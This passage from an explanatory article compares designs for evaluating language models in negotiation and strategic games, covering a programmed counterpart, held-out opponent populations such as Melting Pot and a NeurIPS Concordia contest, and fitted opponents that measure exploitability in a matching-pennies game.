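| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 60.6% | 66.6% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.2% | 56.6% |
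| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 18.9% | 22.2% |
| Script that concedes 30% each time | 99.9% | 38.7% | 42.7% |

The 95% margins of error on the surplus shares are about 1.5 points, so most of these gaps are too large to be due to chance. A simple script did twice as well as GPT-4o-mini, which missed nearly half of the available deals.

Knowing the rules also lets the researchers find out why a model falls short. They reran negotiations while giving the tested model extra information. In one condition, it received the correct probabilities for the program's hidden price limit, urgency and stance, given the offers so far. In another, it was told the actual values of all three. GPT-4o-mini recovered only about 2% of its shortfall even when told the values, so its problem is acting on information. Claude Opus 4.7 gained almost nothing from the probabilities but recovered its whole shortfall when told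 the values, so its difficulty is deciding what to do while uncertain.

Unexpectedly, all 13 models obtained 1 to 6 percentage points less surplus when the tone of the program's messages gave honest hints about its stance than when the tone was uninformative. Friendly messages seem to have led them to concede too much.

A programmed counterpart costs little to run, although Zhang and colleagues also needed a second model, GPT-5.2, to put the program's decisions into words. The design's main weakness is its lack of realism. "Best play" means the best play against these rules, and it might do badly against another opponent. The published formulas for the program's prices and acceptances depend on the tested model's offers and concessions but not on what the model writes, so a model that is good at persuading people could gain nothing from that skill here.

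Zhang and colleagues partly checked whether the results generalize by replacing the invented prices with real ones from a catalog of 831 Amazon products. The ranking of 11 models stayed much the same, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90. But the counterpart followed the same rules in both versions, so this is evidence that the ranking holds for different products, not that it holds against different opponents.

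### Opponents that developers can't prepare for

Anyone can train or tune a model against a public baseline, and a good score might then mean little. The hide-and-seek model trained by Xie and colleagues, for example, beat a simple program by 38 points but lost to GPT-5.4. Developers of image classifiers solved a similar problem by keeping test images out of the training data. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) applied that idea to opponents.

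Melting Pot predates the current language models and tests agents that learn by trial and error in simple video games. Developers may train their agents in a game's world for as long as they like. The test places those agents in the same world with a background population, a group of other agents the developers have never had access to. The agents can't learn during the test. A new background population turns a familiar game into a new problem, so Leibo and colleagues could build more than 80 test scenarios without designing 80 games.

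The Melting Pot paper gives the example of self-driving cars. A manufacturer doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic, and they have to behave well in both cases. Melting Pot therefore tests agents in a "visitor" mode, where they are outnumbered, and a "resident" mode, where they are the majority. In a third mode, self-play, every player is a copy of one tested agent. A two-agent negotiation has no majority, but it can still use Melting Pot's hidden set of opponents, with self-play as a separate test.

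*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a language-model version, a contest held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024. Twenty-five teams submitted agents for five kinds of social situation, including haggling over fruit, choosing a pub with friends and deciding whether to go on strike. The teams could practice on public scenarios, but the organizers ranked the agents on 14 hidden ones with unfamiliar characters. The best submissions then played one another.

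All the agents ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. Teams submitted only the code around it, such as memory and planning steps. The contest therefore compared ways of using a model and gave no evidence about which models are more capable. The method would also work for comparing models if the code stayed the same and the model changed.

The average agent scored 0.426 on a scale from 0 (lowest possible) to 1 (highest), and only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline agent that the organizers supplied. Several participants reported much higher scores on the practice scenarios, and Smith and colleagues suggest that the agents may have been tuned too closely to these. The scores could also have dropped because the hidden scenarios were harder. Running a few untuned agents on both sets would help separate the two explanations.

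The organizers also checked whether the ranking depended on how they combined the results. Besides Elo ratings, they used three methods from voting theory. One of these, Copeland's method, counts how many rivals an agent beats head to head and ignores the margins. Another, ranked pairs, accepts the most lopsided results first and skips any later result that would create a cycle. The same three agents ranked highest under every method. Differences between lower-ranked agents were often small, and Smith and colleagues warn that Elo rankings can be unstable when differences are small.

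Testing against a held-out population estimates a model's average performance against opponents that its developer couldn't prepare for. The average depends on which opponents the organizers chose, and keeping them secret doesn't fix a bad choice. Secrecy is also hard to maintain. Developers learn a little about the hidden opponents from every published score, and once somebody releases the transcripts, the organizers need a new population. Scores from the old and new populations aren't directly comparable. Researchers face the same problem when a commercial baseline shuts down.

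### An opponent fitted to the model's weaknesses

All the designs so far average over opponents that behave the same way toward every tested model. A company that lets an AI agent negotiate for it may care more about what happens when the other side has studied that agent. In game theory, an agent's exploitability is the most that such an opponent could gain against it.

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, measured it in a version of matching pennies. Row and Column choose at the same time, and neither sees the other's choice. These are the prizes in one of the versions, with Row's first:

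| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | $80, $10 | $10, $20 |
| Row plays Bottom | $10, $20 | $20, $10 |

In equilibrium, Row plays Top exactly half the time. Column then expects $15 from either choice, so it can't profit from knowing Row's strategy. If the $80 prize tempts Row to always play Top, Column can always play Right and collect $20, 33% more than the $15 it expects in equilibrium.

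This misled the six models in the study. When they reasoned before answering, they played Top in 95% to 99.7% of these games. In an earlier experiment with the same relative prizes, 96% of people also played Top.

The mistake would have increased Row's earnings against a weak baseline. The next table gives Row's average earnings from two strategies, against a Column that flips a coin and against one that has noticed that Row favors Top.

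| Row's strategy | Column flips a coin | Column always plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Always Top | $45 | $10 |
| Top half the time | $30 | $15 |

Always playing Top looks better by $15 a game when the baseline is the coin-flipper, but it is worse by $5 against an opponent that knows the player always chooses Top.

To estimate exploitability, Foster collected many replies from each model to the same prompt and split them at random into two halves. One half was used to find the opponent's best choice, and the other to measure how much that choice earned. Using the same replies for both would overstate exploitability. Even a model that randomizes perfectly will often pick one option six times out of ten, and an opponent's choice fitted to those replies would make the model look exploitable.

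Foster also ran the games with a tool that gave the model a random number on request. The table shows how much more the fitted opponent earned than its equilibrium payoff, averaged over both roles and all prize levels, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Tested model | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 56.2% (53.4 to 59.0) | 13.7% (10.1 to 17.3) |
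| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.8% (20.1 to 31.4) | −1.5% (−7.3 to 4.3) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 24.1% (21.3 to 26.9) | 11.1% (8.9 to 13.3) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 23.6% (17.9 to 29.3) | 3.7% (−1.9 to 9.3) |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 21.5% (20.2 to 22.8) | 3.9% (2.1 to 5.8) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.9% (13.3 to 18.5) | 6.6% (4.0 to 9.2) |

Every model was exploitable without the random-number tool. When the models had the tool, the opponent made no measurable gain against Haiku or Luna. However, the estimates for Luna and Qwen are almost the same. Only Qwen's is clearly above zero, because Foster collected four times as many replies from Qwen as from Luna. The tool helped only models that chose to use it. In games where Row's top prize was larger than the others, Gemma asked for a random number 7% of the time. When it didn't ask, it had usually already settled on one option.

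These percentages measure the opponent's gain, which can differ from the tested model's loss. In the version above, if Row always plays Top and Column exploits this, Column gains $5 compared with equilibrium, while Row loses $8.75.

Worst-case performance matters more for language models than for most human negotiators. Foster points out that thousands of users may delegate to the same model, so an opponent who learns how it negotiates from dealing with it on one user's behalf can use that knowledge against the others. The risk is smaller for a user who sells one lamp to a stranger, and average performance against likely opponents would be a better guide there.

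Finding the worst case is far easier in this game than in a negotiation. Column has two choices, so Foster could find the better one by comparing their average payoffs. In haggling, an opponent can combine any sequence of offers with any argument, so the researcher has to search for the best strategy, for example by training an opposing model against the tested one. The search may miss that strategy, so its result is only a lower limit on exploitability, and a result near zero could mean that the search was poor. Foster's opponent keeps to one fixed choice per prompt. It is an open question whether an opponent that adapts during play would learn to exploit these models.

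### Matching the design to the question

The counts below are for 30 tested models. A pairing is one tested model against one opponent, however many games they play.

| Design | Question it answers | Pairings | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed baseline | Which model does best against this opponent? | 30 | The answer may change with another opponent |
| Panel of five baselines | Which does best on average against these five, and how much do the results vary? | 150 | Five opponents may not represent the rest |
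| Random pairing | Which does best on average over a stated pool? | Up to one per game | Can hide large differences between opponents |
| Round robin with one rating per model | How do these models rank against one another? | 435 | One number can't describe who does well against whom |
| SWIM | Where does a new model belong in an existing ranking? | 5 for a 31st model | Few opponents, mostly of similar strength |
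| Programmed counterpart | How far is each model from the best play, and why? | 30 for each version of the program | Real opponents may not follow the program's rules |
| Held-out population | Does the skill carry over to opponents the developer couldn't prepare for? | 30 for each hidden opponent | The organizers must keep replacing the opponents |
| Fitted opponent | How much could an opponent gain by studying this model? | 30, each with its own opponent | In complex games, a search may miss the worst case |
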